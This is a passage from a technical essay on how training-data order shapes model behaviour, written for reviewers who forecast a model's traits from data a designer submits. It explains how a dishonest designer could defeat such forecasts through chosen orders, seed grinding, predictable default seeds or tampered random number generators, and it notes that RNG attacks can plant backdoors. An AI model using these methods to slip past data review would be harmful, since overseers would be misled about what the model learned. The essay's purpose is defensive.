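| Luo and colleagues, best text last | 1.5 billion | 1.64 percent | Yes, the learning-rate schedule and the averaging of weights |
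| Schoenegger and colleagues, Llama | 97 million | 4.62 points | No, but the shuffled model's loss had risen during training |
| Schoenegger and colleagues, RoBERTa | 126 million | 12.42 points | Yes, the program skipped half of the documents in each epoch |

For models with more than a few hundred million parameters and plenty of data, shuffling would therefore probably lower benchmark scores by around 1 to 3 percent, and possibly not at all under a standard learning-rate schedule. Developers could keep the larger benefit of a late stage of high-quality data by shuffling only within stages.

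Even a 2 percent gain may be worth having on an expensive training run, so some developers will want to use a sorted order. Any data designer, honest or not, therefore has a plausible reason to propose one.

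## What do forecasts made from training data assume about order?

Most published methods for predicting a model from its training data make the same prediction regardless of the data's order. The few that account for order need a record of an actual training run, and they become less accurate or require too much compute as the run gets longer. A reviewer who receives data in a proposed order therefore has no established way to predict how that order will affect the model.

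### Which examples are in the dataset

*Datamodels* (2022) describes a way to learn how data affects a model. The researchers train a network on a random subset of the training data and record how strongly the network favours the right answer on one test example. They repeat this with many random subsets, then fit a formula that predicts the result from a list of ones and zeros showing which training examples were in the subset. To check the formula, they train on new random subsets and measure its squared error.

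The list has an entry for each example but none for the example's position in the training order. If every run shuffles its subset, as training programs normally do, the formula estimates an average over random orders. For the one-parameter model with 100 As and 100 Bs, it would predict a final w of 0, but at a learning rate of 0.1 the actual value can be anywhere from −1 to +1, depending on the order.

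Influence functions avoid most of the retraining. They estimate how the loss on a test example would change if one training example were missing:

influence = ∇ℓ(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(example)

Here ℓ is the loss on one example, and H is the Hessian of the loss on the whole training set. Every term is computed from the finished model. The usual derivation assumes that training finds the parameters with the lowest total loss, which doesn't depend on the order of the examples. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) points out that two copies of a document therefore get the same score, even if one appeared at the start of training and the other at the end.

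In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) tested two leading estimators by removing a random 1 percent of the training data and retraining. They measured accuracy by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predictions rank the outcomes perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was about 0.25 for a small CIFAR-10 network, and the estimates were no better than guessing for a fine-tuned language model with 2 billion parameters. The test was demanding because it held the data order and starting parameters fixed, while the estimators predict an average over runs.

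### The mixture of sources

Developers of language models often want to know how much web text, code or mathematics to include. A data-mixing law predicts the loss from these proportions. A common version is

Lᵢ = cᵢ + bᵢ exp(−Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ pⱼ)

where Lᵢ is the final loss on text of type i, pⱼ is the share of source j, and researchers fit the other numbers to small training runs. In *Aioli* (2024), this formula accounted for 99.1 percent of the variation in loss, averaged over six collections of data. Ge, Ma and Chen (2024), in *BiMix*, also included the amount of data. Their predictions had an average error of less than 0.2 percent when they extrapolated the loss, and accounted for more than 97 percent of the variation on new mixtures.

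These forecasts are impressively accurate, but they predict loss, not behaviour, and they assume the mixture stays constant throughout training. In the mathematics experiment from the previous section, runs with the same mixture had different final losses depending on when the mathematics came. A fixed-mixture law would predict the same loss for all of them.

*Aioli* also tests a law that allows the mixture to change between stages of training. The law predicts how much the loss will fall in each stage from that stage's mixture, using different coefficients for each stage, and it accounted for 94.7 percent of the variation. It can therefore represent a plan with code early and mathematics late. But the coefficients for a late stage describe a model already trained on the earlier stages, so they may be wrong if the designer reorders those stages. The law also ignores the order of documents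 within a stage.

### Reading the data for signs of a trait

To forecast whether a model will become dishonest or flattering, a reviewer needs a measure more closely tied to behaviour than loss is. One such measure, introduced in 2025, uses persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits. Researchers find the vector for a trait by comparing the model's activity when prompts bring out the trait with its activity when they don't. Before training, they can run the training text through the model and measure how far, on average, the model's activity points in that direction.

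That average is the same for every order. The method also measures all the text with the untrained model, whereas in the real run the model has already been changed by earlier documents when it trains on each new one. The directions seem fairly stable. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions taken from early in pretraining could still steer the fully trained OLMo-3-7B-Instruct.

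Forecasts made without training the model can get the direction of a change right but its size wrong. The method in *From Data to Behavior* (2026) predicted that a hidden preference would appear in 23.2 percent of a 32-billion-parameter model's answers, but after training the figure was 63.4 percent. The forecast was still more useful than those from simpler text checks, which predicted zero. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the forecast took 449 seconds and training took 2,519.

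*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses trait directions during training instead. At each checkpoint, the researchers give the model 115 neutral prompts and measure its position along each direction. These measurements reflect the data order because they come from the model being trained, but the developer has to start the run to get them.

A reviewer could also ask a language model to read the data. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested this with more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would increase a fault such as deception or flattery. Each forecaster's score was how often it gave a higher probability to a case where the fault increased than to one where it didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when asked directly.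 The best system scored 0.801 by combining a language model's reading of the dataset with how common the fault usually is and how often the target model already showed it. That language model sampled between 100 and 200 of the dataset's 1,000 examples, and none of the system's inputs described the order in which the target model would train on them.

### Training a smaller model first

A proxy model is a model that is smaller or needs less compute, which a developer trains on the same data to predict the result of the main run. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) examined this practice in more than 20,000 runs. When the proxies used a learning rate below 0.0001, their ranking of datasets had a correlation above 0.92 with the larger models' ranking for all three types of network. At standard learning rates, choosing from the proxies' top few datasets could raise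 the larger model's loss by more than 0.25.

A proxy model has to train in some order, so order can affect its forecast. Order effects shrink as the learning rate falls, so a proxy trained at a low learning rate is probably less sensitive to order. It could rank datasets well but miss an order effect that would appear in the main run. If the reviewer reshuffles the data for the proxy, the proxy run won't test the designer's order.

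Proxies can also help predict behaviour. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained models to show more of one trait and measured what happened to 23 others. The best predictor was the effect of the same training on other models, with a rank correlation of 0.71. Instructing a model to show the trait gave 0.58, and forecasts by the language model Claude Opus 5.5 gave about 0.35. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination once, so they couldn't separate forecasting errors from the ordinary effects of a particular shuffle.

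### Methods that take order into account

Wang and colleagues replace the usual influence formula with one that depends on when an example appears. To estimate the effect of removing an example at step t, they start with its gradient at that step and follow the change through all the later updates:

ηₜ ∇ℓ(test)ᵀ [(I − ηH) for every later step, multiplied together] ∇ℓ(example at step t)

I is the identity matrix, which leaves a gradient unchanged. With one parameter and a curvature of 1, each later step multiplies the effect by 1 − η, which gives the η(1 − η)ᵐ weighting from the earlier example.

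Wang and colleagues checked these estimates against actual retraining only for a small network trained on handwritten digits, where the two correlated strongly. They then applied the method to a 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained on 1 percent of the Pile. Examples had the most influence in a short period at the start, much less during a long middle period, and gradually more towards the end. The formula assumes plain SGD and only approximates training with Adam.

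*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adapted the calculation to AdamW. This raised the rank correlation between the method's predictions and the results of actual retraining from 0.48 to 0.84 for GPT-2, a small language model, at the lowest learning rate tested. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the correlation was 0.67 at the lowest learning rate but only 0.28 at a rate twelve times as high. Errors also grew with the number of training steps after the removed example. The method takes the order from the training log, so it can explain a past run but can't forecast a new one.

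MAGIC, which Ilyas and Engstrom introduced, also follows one exact run. It fixes the starting parameters and the data order, then works backward through every update to calculate how the result would change if each example counted slightly more or less. When they removed 1 percent of the data, the rank correlation was 0.96 for the CIFAR-10 network and 0.97 for the language model. The correlation fell when they removed larger shares, up to 20 percent. Each test example requires three to five times as much computing as training the model.

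Ilyas and Engstrom divide the squared error of a forecast into two parts. One is the gap between the forecast and the average result over many runs, which a better method can reduce. The other comes from differences between runs, and no forecast based on the data alone can remove it. Fixing the data order and starting parameters eliminates this part, but the forecast then applies only to the run with that order and those parameters.

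Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, found that MAGIC works much less well over a long training run. When they applied it to all 30,518 training steps of an 86-million-parameter arithmetic model, it produced numbers too large for the computer to store. Limiting the size of those numbers fixed this, but the rank correlation was only 0.17 to 0.22, compared with 0.86 to 0.99 over stretches of 100 steps in a larger model.

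They also found almost no agreement between rankings of the same blocks of text across runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers, with correlations of 0.09 at most. But the same categories of data, such as worked examples and basic arithmetic facts, had unusually strong effects in every run. A change of order may therefore affect forecasts about a whole category less than forecasts about individual documents.

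### Predicting the result of a new order

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the Effects of Sample Training Orders for Large Language Models*, address the reviewer's problem more directly. They train a model once in a reference order and save its parameters after each batch. They then calculate the step that every batch would have caused at every saved point, and how that step would change if the parameters were slightly different. To estimate the result of a new order, they add up the steps in that order:

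γₜ₊₁ = γₜ − η [Γ(θₜ, B) + (γₜ − θₜ) ∇Γ(θₜ, B)]

Here θₜ are the saved parameters, γₜ are the estimated ones, B is the next batch in the new order, and Γ is Adam's step before the learning rate scales it. The last term corrects for the distance between the two runs. A second version of the method adds a correction based on the square of that distance.

They tested both versions on a 636-million-parameter model and ten random orders of the same batches. The table gives the average error in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. For comparison, they picked random values between the best and worst of the ten actual results.

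| Number of batches | Random value | First version | Second version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.009 |
| 16 | 0.092 | 0.065 | 0.070 |
| 32 | 0.037 | 0.029 | 0.019 |
| 64 | 0.064 | 0.045 | 0.032 |
| 128 | 0.058 | 0.037 | 0.028 |
| 256 | 0.047 | 0.021 | 0.037 |

Random values are a weak baseline, since always guessing the middle of the range, which ignores order, would usually reduce the error by 20 to 30 percent. The first version did little better than that with up to 64 batches, and the second did no better with 16 or 256. Both versions probably contain some information about order, but ten orders per test are too few to show how much.

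The method would also be impractical for a long run. It needs a calculation for every combination of batch and saved point, so a full Pythia run would require about 20 billion calculations, while training the model in the new order would take 143,000 updates.

A tool that predicts the effect of an order can also help someone choose one. Yang and colleagues used their estimates to search for the order with the lowest perplexity, then trained models in the orders they found, which beat a shuffled order at all six batch counts. With 256 batches, the best order reached a perplexity of 1.318, compared with 1.370 for the shuffled order. They wanted to build a better curriculum, but a designer could replace perplexity with another score.

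Such a tool may help the designer more than the reviewer. The reviewer needs an accurate estimate for the one order the designer submits. The designer can use rough estimates to find promising orders, test a few by training, and submit the one that works best.

### Right on average, wrong for the actual run

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat the starting parameters and batches as random, and predict how removing data would change the distribution of possible results. In a small curve-fitting problem, removing one example hardly changed the average prediction but made results vary much more between runs, which a forecast of the average would have missed. They tested the idea only on small problems. Forecasting a distribution is appropriate when the order really is random, but not when a designer chooses it.

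The important quantity is then the gap between the designer's preferred order and a typical one. Let b(D, π) be the behaviour score of a model trained on data D in order π, such as the share of harmful requests it complies with, averaged over random starting parameters. For a designer who wants a high score,

gap = highest b(D, π) − average b(D, π) over random orders

The highest score is the maximum over all the orders the designer is allowed to propose. (A designer who wants a low score would use the minimum instead.) If the designer can find and use the best order, even a perfect forecast of the average score will be wrong by the difference between the highest score and the average.

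The one-parameter model shows how this happens. Suppose w is the advantage that a credit model gives to men, and the lender considers the model unfair if w is above 0.5. The dataset has two As, which raise w, and two Bs, which lower it. With w starting at 0 and a learning rate of 0.5, the six possible orders give these results:

| Order | Final w |
| --- | --- |
| A, A, B, B | −0.56 |
| A, B, A, B | −0.31 |
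| B, A, A, B | −0.19 |
| A, B, B, A | +0.19 |
| B, A, B, A | +0.31 |
| B, B, A, A | +0.56 |

Across random orders, the average w is 0 and one order in six produces an unfair model, so a reviewer who predicts this is right if the order is random. But if the designer submits B, B, A, A, the model is certain to be unfair, and w is 0.56 higher than the average. If the behaviour score is 1 for an unfair model and 0 for a fair one, the score for this order is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83, higher than the average.

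The reviewer could try more random orders and still miss the risk. With 100 examples of each type and a learning rate of 0.1, the designer's best order gives a w of +1, but a reviewer who trained on a hundred shuffles would very rarely get a w above 0.7. For the same reason, we can't infer the size of the gap from the ordinary differences between language-model runs.

If an order beats the random average, the gap is at least as large as the difference between them. The orders that made the income models less fair to women are one example, and those that Yang and colleagues found are probably another. Nobody appears to have measured the gap for behaviours such as deception or compliance with harmful requests in a large language model.

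### When the designer knows the forecasting method

Researchers have tested forecasters against data designed to have effects that are hard to predict, but they varied only the data's content. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, built an automated search for fine-tuning datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in ways AI forecasters fail to predict. They kept the training procedure fixed and found 6,575 such datasets for eight behaviours.

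They then tested people and a leading language model on 64 datasets, some more surprising than others. Machine-learning researchers correctly predicted a side effect in 63 percent of trials and the language model in 86 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. So a designer who optimises the content against a forecaster can produce data whose side effects experts find very hard to predict. The language model's higher score, however, includes the less surprising datasets.

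Chen and colleagues haven't tested their forecaster on data disguised to mislead it. The persona-vector and data-mixing results described here also come from data that nobody had arranged to defeat the forecast. Yang and colleagues did choose orders deliberately, but they did so to lower perplexity, and they did not forecast behaviour.

No published study appears to have tested a behaviour forecast against a training order chosen to make the forecast wrong. A small version of this experiment should be feasible, since the fine-tuning datasets that Chen and colleagues built for particular faults have only 1,000 examples each. Researchers could collect forecasts for one of these datasets, train a model on it in perhaps fifty random orders, and then have a second team search for orders that make the forecasts wrong. They could repeat the test with forecasters who know the proposed order, to see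 whether knowing it helps.

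## What does a random order guarantee?

If the training order is random, the data designer can't choose it, so the probability of each outcome depends only on the data and the training recipe. The outcome of any single run is still uncertain.

The guarantee requires the order to be uniform, meaning that every permutation of the examples is equally likely, and independent of the data and of whoever designed them. The chance that a run produces some behaviour then equals the share of orders that produce it. In the credit example with two As and two Bs, the chance of an unfair model is one in six.

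An order can look random and still fail the second condition. Suppose the designer knows that the shuffle will read row 3 of the file, then rows 1, 4 and 2. The designer can then write the file as B, A, B, A, so that the program trains on B, B, A, A, the one order that gives an unfair model. The data must therefore be final before anyone draws the order, or at least before the designer can learn it.

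Under these conditions, it is no longer a mistake to forecast the result of training without considering the order of the data, as long as the forecast gives probabilities. But the designer still chooses the data, and if most orders of that data lead to an unfair model, a random order probably will too.

### The average over all orders

The epoch expansion shows what a random order does on average. With N batches, the order entered through the term

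η² Σ Hⱼ gₖ, summed over every pair in which batch k comes before batch j

Take batches 3 and 7. In half of all orders, batch 3 comes first and the pair contributes H₇g₃. In the other half it contributes H₃g₇. The same is true of every pair, so the average over all orders is

(η²/2) Σ Hⱼ gₖ, summed over all j and k that differ

This depends on the batches, the parameters at the start of the epoch and the learning rate, but not on the order of the batches. Smith and colleagues derive it by pairing each order with its reverse, so that for any two batches, each comes first in one of the two orders. *Learning to Shuffle* (Nguyen, Phan and Kalagnanam, 2026) proves the same result with an explicit bound on the remainder.

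The average is usually not zero. In the one-parameter example it was zero at the starting point, but only because A and B had the same curvature. If we replace B with a more sharply curved type S, whose loss is (3/2)(w + ⅓)², the gradients of A and S at w = 0 are equal and opposite, so 0 still minimizes their combined loss. Starting there with a learning rate of 0.1, A then S ends at −0.03 and S then A ends at +0.01. The average is −0.01, exactly as the formula predicts. If the program repeats this with a fresh shuffle every epoch, the average w settles at about −0.027.

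To see where this shift comes from, write g and H for the gradient and Hessian of the average loss over the whole dataset. The sum over different batches is the sum over all pairs minus the pairs of a batch with itself:

Σ Hⱼ gₖ = N² H g − Σ Hⱼ gⱼ

The first part would appear even if the program followed the full-dataset gradient in infinitely small steps, because that path bends. The second part comes from using batches. Since Hⱼgⱼ is half the gradient of ‖gⱼ‖², the squared length of the batch's gradient, the average run behaves as if it were following a slightly different loss:

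L + (η/4N) Σ ‖gⱼ‖²

Researchers call this implicit regularisation, because training acts as if the loss included an extra penalty, which is smaller where the individual batches have small gradients. In the example, moving w slightly to the left of 0 shrinks the gradient of S faster than it increases that of A, so the penalty shifts the minimum to the left. The modified loss has its minimum at −0.022, close to the actual −0.027. The difference comes from the higher-order terms.

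When the order is random, the part of the order effect that differs between shuffles tends to cancel over many steps, but the penalty has the same direction in every shuffle and builds up. LeDoux's claim that order effects cancel under random ordering is therefore too loose. *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) reports that a particular order instead pushes later gradients in the epoch to line up with earlier ones. A designer who chooses the order therefore decides which batches' gradients the others are pushed to line up with, while a random order treats all batches alike.

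The penalty can be useful. Smith and colleagues trained an image network on CIFAR-10 at a learning rate of 1/512, too low for the penalty to have much effect. When they added the penalty to the loss explicitly, test accuracy rose. The best strength for it was 1/64, which was also the best learning rate for ordinary training. This fits the idea that a moderately high learning rate helps partly because it strengthens the penalty.

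They also worked out what happens when the program randomly regroups the examples into batches as well as reordering the batches. Part of the penalty then applies to differences between the gradients of individual examples, with a strength proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Even if the order is perfectly random, a reviewer can't predict the average run without knowing both settings.

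As before, the expansion is accurate only when the learning rate times the number of batches is small. *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement* (Beneventano, 2023) drops one of the expansion's assumptions and allows the learning rate times the curvature to be as large as it is in real training. The average effect remains, but mainly along directions in which the loss is nearly flat. A reviewer doesn't have to calculate this effect, because trial runs with random orders already include it.

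### How much runs still differ

Individual runs still scatter around the average. In the example with 100 As and 100 Bs, the standard deviation of the final w across shuffles is 0.22 at a learning rate of 0.1, 0.035 at 0.01, 0.0007 at 0.001, and 0.000008 at 0.0001. The last tenfold cut in the learning rate reduces the spread about ninetyfold, close to the hundredfold reduction that a term proportional to η² would give.

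A model trained at a low learning rate also learns less in 200 steps, so this comparison makes the low rate look slightly better than it is. But if training continues at 0.001 with a new shuffle every epoch, the spread levels off at only 0.0013.

Nguyen and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far apart any two orders can end after one epoch of n steps. Leaving out the remainder, it is

L G η² n(n − 1)

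where L is the highest curvature of any example's loss and G is the largest gradient. For our 200 examples at a learning rate of 0.001, the limit with its remainder comes to about 0.05. The two blocked orders, As first and Bs first, actually end 0.018 apart. For a large network the limit is of little use, since nobody knows L and G and the remainder can be enormous.

The spread is likely to be wider in practice, for two reasons. With momentum or AdamW, the spread over a short stretch of training falls only in proportion to the learning rate, as Sweeney's experiments showed. And a lower learning rate doesn't help when a model can end up in different valleys. If the program shuffles one A, one B and a hundred Cs, then by symmetry half of the orders take the model to the left of the ridge and half to the right, at any learning rate. The average w is 0, where almost no run ends, so a forecast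 for such a model has to give the odds of ending in each valley.

The practical way to measure the spread is to train several times with independently drawn random orders. Randomness helps a reviewer most here, because the trial runs and the main run come from the same distribution if their data and settings are the same. The reviewer can then also use the main run to check the procedure. If its result is five standard deviations from the trial runs' mean, the cause is probably something other than an unlucky shuffle.

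Ten runs usually give the standard deviation across orders to within about a quarter of its value, but they are much less informative about rare failures. If none of the ten shows a behaviour, it could still occur in as many as 26 percent of orders, at the 95 percent confidence level. Fifty runs without it lower that limit to 6 percent, and about 300 lower it to 1 percent.

Few developers can afford to repeat a large run even ten times, so most would have to use smaller models, where some failures don't appear. In the *PolyPythias* experiment, two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters went wrong, while the smaller models had no such failures. Even at 410 million parameters, three runs picked at random from those ten would include neither bad run nearly half the time.

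Another way to reduce computation is to save the model near the end of the main run and repeat only the last stretch in several random orders. In the one-parameter bowl at a learning rate of 0.1, this would capture nearly all of the spread, because recent examples have most of the influence on the final parameter. It would miss differences that arise early, such as which valley the model entered.

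### Which shuffle to use

Some ways of shuffling data leave much of the designer's order in place. Many programs use a shuffle buffer to avoid loading a large dataset into memory. The program fills the buffer with the first examples in the file, picks one at random to train on, and replaces it with the next example from the file.

Suppose the designer delivers 100 As followed by 100 Bs, and the program trains for one epoch at a learning rate of 0.1.

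| How the program reads the file | Average final w | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In file order | −1.00 | 0 |
| Through a buffer of 10 examples | −1.00 | less than 0.01 |
| Through a buffer of 100 examples | −0.27 | 0.21 |
| In blocks of 10, with the blocks shuffled | 0 | 0.68 |
| Fully shuffled | 0 | 0.22 |

The small buffer has almost no effect, because an example can't come out much earlier than its place in the file. Even a buffer that holds half the dataset leaves a clear bias towards the Bs.

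Shuffling whole blocks removes the bias but triples the spread, because each block here is all As or all Bs. Nguyen and colleagues recommend block shuffling because averages over blocks vary less than individual examples do. However, they compare blocks with the same number of single examples, and the blocks contain far more data. For equal amounts of data, block shuffling reduces the noise only if the blocks are more evenly mixed than random ones would be, and a designer who controls the file decides how they are mixed.

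A full shuffle needs little memory. The program can assign every example at random to one of a thousand smaller files, then load and shuffle each file in turn. The resulting order is as random as if the program had shuffled everything at once.

The program should also shuffle the examples before it forms batches. Suppose it trains on batches of two that the designer has already packed, and shuffles only the batches. If each batch contains one A and one B, w stays at 0 in every order. If each contains two As or two Bs, the standard deviation is 0.21. Random grouping gives 0.15, so the designer can make the outcome more or less predictable by choosing how to pack the batches. Similarly, a program that joins documents into longer sequences to train a language model should shuffle the documents before joining them.

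When training lasts several epochs, the program can reuse one random order or draw a new one each time. The designer controls neither, so the guarantee holds for both, but the spread differs. Over a long run at a learning rate of 0.001, the standard deviation of w is 0.0041 with one repeated shuffle and 0.0013 with fresh ones. An unlucky order that repeats keeps pushing the same way, whereas fresh orders partly offset one another. (If the program repeats the designer's file order instead, w settles at −0.05.)

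Nguyen and colleagues compared these options on standard datasets. When they trained a model to predict California house prices at a constant learning rate, the training loss was 0.376 with fresh shuffles, 0.460 with one repeated shuffle and 0.569 in file order. The standard deviation between runs was 0.005 with fresh shuffles and 0.030 with the repeated one. On a set of clothing images, a neural network trained with Adam also had a lower loss with fresh shuffles, but the spread between runs was about the same.

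Batch normalisation is a further reason to avoid repeating a shuffle. If the batches never change, the network always rescales each example with the same other examples, and it fits a distorted version of the data. Wu, Yun and Sra (2023), in *On the Training Instability of Shuffling SGD with Batch Normalization*, prove for a simple network that this distortion depends on the shuffle used, while training with fresh shuffles averages over all possible shuffles. In their experiments with simple networks on real data, training with one repeated shuffle often diverged, meaning the loss kept growing.

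A repeated shuffle can still be the better choice for some purposes. LeDoux's addition model learned with one but not with fresh shuffles. Because the two designs differ, anyone making a forecast has to specify which one it assumes. They are the same in single-pass pretraining, so the choice matters mainly for fine-tuning over several epochs.

A program can also sample with replacement, drawing each example from the full dataset, including examples it has already used. The designer can't control this either, but in an epoch's worth of draws about 37 percent of the examples never appear. At a learning rate of 0.001, that raises the standard deviation after one epoch from 0.0007 to 0.013. At 0.1, it makes little difference. *Random Reshuffling for Smooth Convex Optimization* (Liu, 2026) proves a general version of this. For smooth, bowl-shaped losses, the worst-case error with fresh shuffling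 is never larger than with replacement, apart from constant factors, and it is smaller once the learning rate is low enough for the size of the dataset.

### What else to randomise, and what to fix

A designer might also set inputs other than the order. The starting parameters can determine which valley a model enters, so the program should draw them at random too, independently of the designer. The same applies to dropout, the random crops and flips in image training, and the random sampling of the model's answers in reinforcement learning. When fine-tuning starts from an existing model, as it usually does, the reviewer needs to know which one.

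Someone independent of the designer should fix the learning-rate schedule, batch size, optimiser settings, number of epochs and boundaries between training stages, and tell the reviewer before the forecast. Learning rates have no natural equivalent of a uniform shuffle, and a randomly chosen one could easily ruin the run. The designer shouldn't choose the schedule either, because it can reverse the effect of the data's timing, as the experiments with mathematical text showed. The batch size and optimiser settings also affect the average outcome and the spread.

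The rule for when to stop belongs on that list too, because someone who can pick which epoch's model to keep can still choose the outcome when every order is random. At a learning rate of 0.1 with fresh shuffles, each epoch of the 200-example model ends at a new, nearly independent value of w with a standard deviation of 0.22. The chance that a single epoch ends with w above 0.5, which the lender in the credit example counts as unfair, is about 1 percent. Over a hundred epochs, it is more likely than not that at least one will.

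### What a developer gives up

Some orders train a model faster than a random one. A good order keeps the updates balanced throughout the epoch, so the model never drifts far in one direction. In the one-parameter example, alternating As and Bs ended at −0.05, while shuffled orders typically ended about 0.2 away from the best compromise.

*GraB* (Lu, Guo and De Sa, 2022) introduced a method that finds balanced orders during training. The program subtracts the previous epoch's average gradient from each example's gradient. It then adds the result to a running total or subtracts it, whichever keeps the total smaller. In the next epoch, the examples it added come first, in their existing order, and those it subtracted come last, in reverse. Over several epochs, examples whose gradients point in opposite directions become more evenly spread.

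After T updates on n examples, GraB's worst-case limit on the remaining error shrinks like T^(−2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. The limit for random shuffling is n^(1/3) times larger, which is a factor of 100 for a million examples. That factor compares theoretical limits and is not a measured speed-up. In tests on images, text and the fine-tuning of a very small language model, GraB generally learned faster than random shuffling and needed little extra memory.

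GraB's benefit can depend on adapting the order during the run. Lu and colleagues reused the final order from a finished GraB run, unchanged, in a new run. This worked as well as GraB on a task with a bowl-shaped loss, but not for a neural network on CIFAR-10, probably because a good order depends on which solution the model is approaching. A designer who delivers a file in a supposedly faster order may therefore provide much less benefit than GraB does.

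A developer could use GraB to order the data instead of accepting the designer's order, but this would weaken the guarantee. The designer would no longer choose the order directly, but the order would still depend on the data, which the designer chooses. A reviewer could still forecast the result from trial runs that use GraB, but could not assume that all orders are equally likely.

It is unclear how much large language models could gain from GraB. *Coordinating Distributed Example Orders for Provably Accelerated Training* (2023) extended it to training on several machines. The researchers found that the method works best over multiple epochs, but they lacked the resources to test it on pretraining from scratch. Single-pass pretraining has no previous epoch for the method to use.

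Reversing the order is a simpler improvement. If the program goes through the batches in any order and then in reverse, every pair of batches occurs in both orders, and the order-dependent term in η² cancels. At a learning rate of 0.1, the sequences A, B, A, B and B, A, B, A end 0.036 apart, while A, B, B, A and B, A, A, B end only 0.004 apart. But reversal can't replace a random order at ordinary learning rates. If 100 As and then 100 Bs are followed by the same batches in reverse, the sequence is 100 As, 200 Bs and 100 As, and w still ends at +1. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, reversing a random order every other epoch did about as well as fresh shuffling.

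Nguyen and colleagues had a language model search for better shuffling programs. The best one combined block shuffling with occasional reversals. At a constant learning rate, it produced a training loss 0.1 to 5 percent lower than fresh shuffles did on six simple problems. When the learning rate fell during training, as it usually does, most of the advantage disappeared, and on one problem the program did slightly worse. These gains, like the 1 to 3 percent that curricula add to language-model scores, are small enough that a developer who needs a trustworthy forecast could reasonably give them up.

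## Who should draw the random numbers, and how can that be checked?

The random numbers should come from a public source or be drawn jointly by several parties with different interests, and only after everyone has fixed the data, the code and the forecast. Neither the data designer nor the operator (the person or company that runs the training) should be able to choose them. An auditor can then recompute the full correct order. Confirming that the operator trained in that order is harder, and the methods that need less computation can miss cheating that affects only a few updates.

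### Choosing among seeds

A shuffle computed from a seed is random only to people who neither know the seed nor chose it. Someone who picks the seed can try many and keep the one whose result suits them, which is called seed grinding. They can't get every possible order this way. A hundred As and a hundred Bs have about 9 × 10⁵⁸ possible arrangements, and a 32-bit seed can produce at most 4.3 billion of them, so almost certainly no seed puts all the As last.

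In the one-parameter example, shuffles at a learning rate of 0.1 leave w around 0, with a standard deviation of 0.22. Someone who tries 1,000 seeds and keeps the one with the highest w should get about 0.65, roughly three standard deviations above the mean. With a million seeds, they should get about 0.85. The blocked order with all the As last gives 1.00, so searching through 1,000 ordinary shuffles recovers about two thirds of the effect that shuffling was supposed to remove.

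If a share p of all orders produces some behaviour, the chance of finding at least one such order among k seeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If one training order in a thousand makes a credit model unfair, a designer who tries 1,000 random seeds has a 63 percent chance of finding such an order, and a designer who tries 5,000 has a 99 percent chance. The order they submit would pass any general test of randomness, because it is an ordinary shuffle.

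The main obstacle to searching for a seed is the computing required. If each trial is a full training run, trying 1,000 seeds takes 1,000 times as much computing as the training itself, and nobody would do that for a large language model. Fine-tuning on a thousand examples takes little enough computing to repeat that often. For larger runs, a proxy model that needs 1 percent of the computing would reduce the search to the equivalent of ten full runs, but it would also find less effective seeds. If the proxy results have a correlation of 0.3 with the real ones, the seed that does best among 1,000 proxies will on average be only about 0.9 standard deviations from the mean in the real run.

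The search also takes less compute when only the end of the run matters. In the income models that Ganesh and colleagues studied, the last of 300 epochs largely determined the fairness score. A designer could save one model near the end of training and, for each seed, train a copy of it on only the final epoch that the seed would produce. A thousand of these trials take 1,000 epochs, or little more than three full runs.

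### Weak and tampered generators

A data designer may not need to choose the seed if they can guess it. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) examines how popular machine-learning software picks a seed when the user doesn't supply one.

| Software | Default seed |
| --- | --- |
| PyTorch | Random data from the operating system, except on 32-bit Windows, where it uses the system time |
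| TensorFlow | Random data from the operating system |
| JAX | None, because the user has to supply one |
| Keras | The fixed text "global_seed" |
| TensorFlow's version of Keras | A random number from 1 to a billion |

If a program shuffles with a fixed default seed, anyone with a copy of the software can compute the shuffle in advance and arrange the data file so that it comes out in the order they want. A seed taken from the clock is not much safer. Prabhu and colleagues calculate that someone who knows the starting time to within ten seconds has only about ten million seeds to try, even if the clock counts microseconds.

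Attacks can be grouped by what the attacker controls. An attacker who controls only the seed can harm a model's performance, privacy or fairness. One who controls the framework, or a library it depends on, can also plant backdoors or make a model appear more robust than it is. In each case, the attacker may exploit an existing weakness or insert altered code into the software before the developer installs it.

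The RNGGuard tool finds the functions in PyTorch that use random numbers and replaces unsafe calls when the program runs. Its basic mode, which supplies seeds from the operating system, raised the time for one epoch of CIFAR-10 training from 15 to 22 seconds. A second mode, which also runs statistical tests on the random numbers, took 132 seconds. This mode raises a warning when a sample would be less than 1 percent likely without tampering, so it should also give a false alarm for about one in a hundred untampered samples.

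RNGGuard protects an honest operator from outsiders, but a dishonest operator could restart the program until a new seed gave the result they wanted. If the operating system supplies the seeds, an auditor can't tell how many the operator tried.

Statistical tests can fail to detect that someone has tampered with a random number generator. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) attacked randomised smoothing, a method that adds random noise to an input many times to estimate how large a disturbance a classifier can withstand. They changed one bit in every 64 that the generator produced. This made the estimates wrong by a factor of up to 81, but the generator still passed the test suite recommended by NIST, the US standards agency, at its default settings. The attack affected the evaluation of a trained model rather than its training, but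 a generator used to shuffle training data could have a similar flaw that the tests miss.

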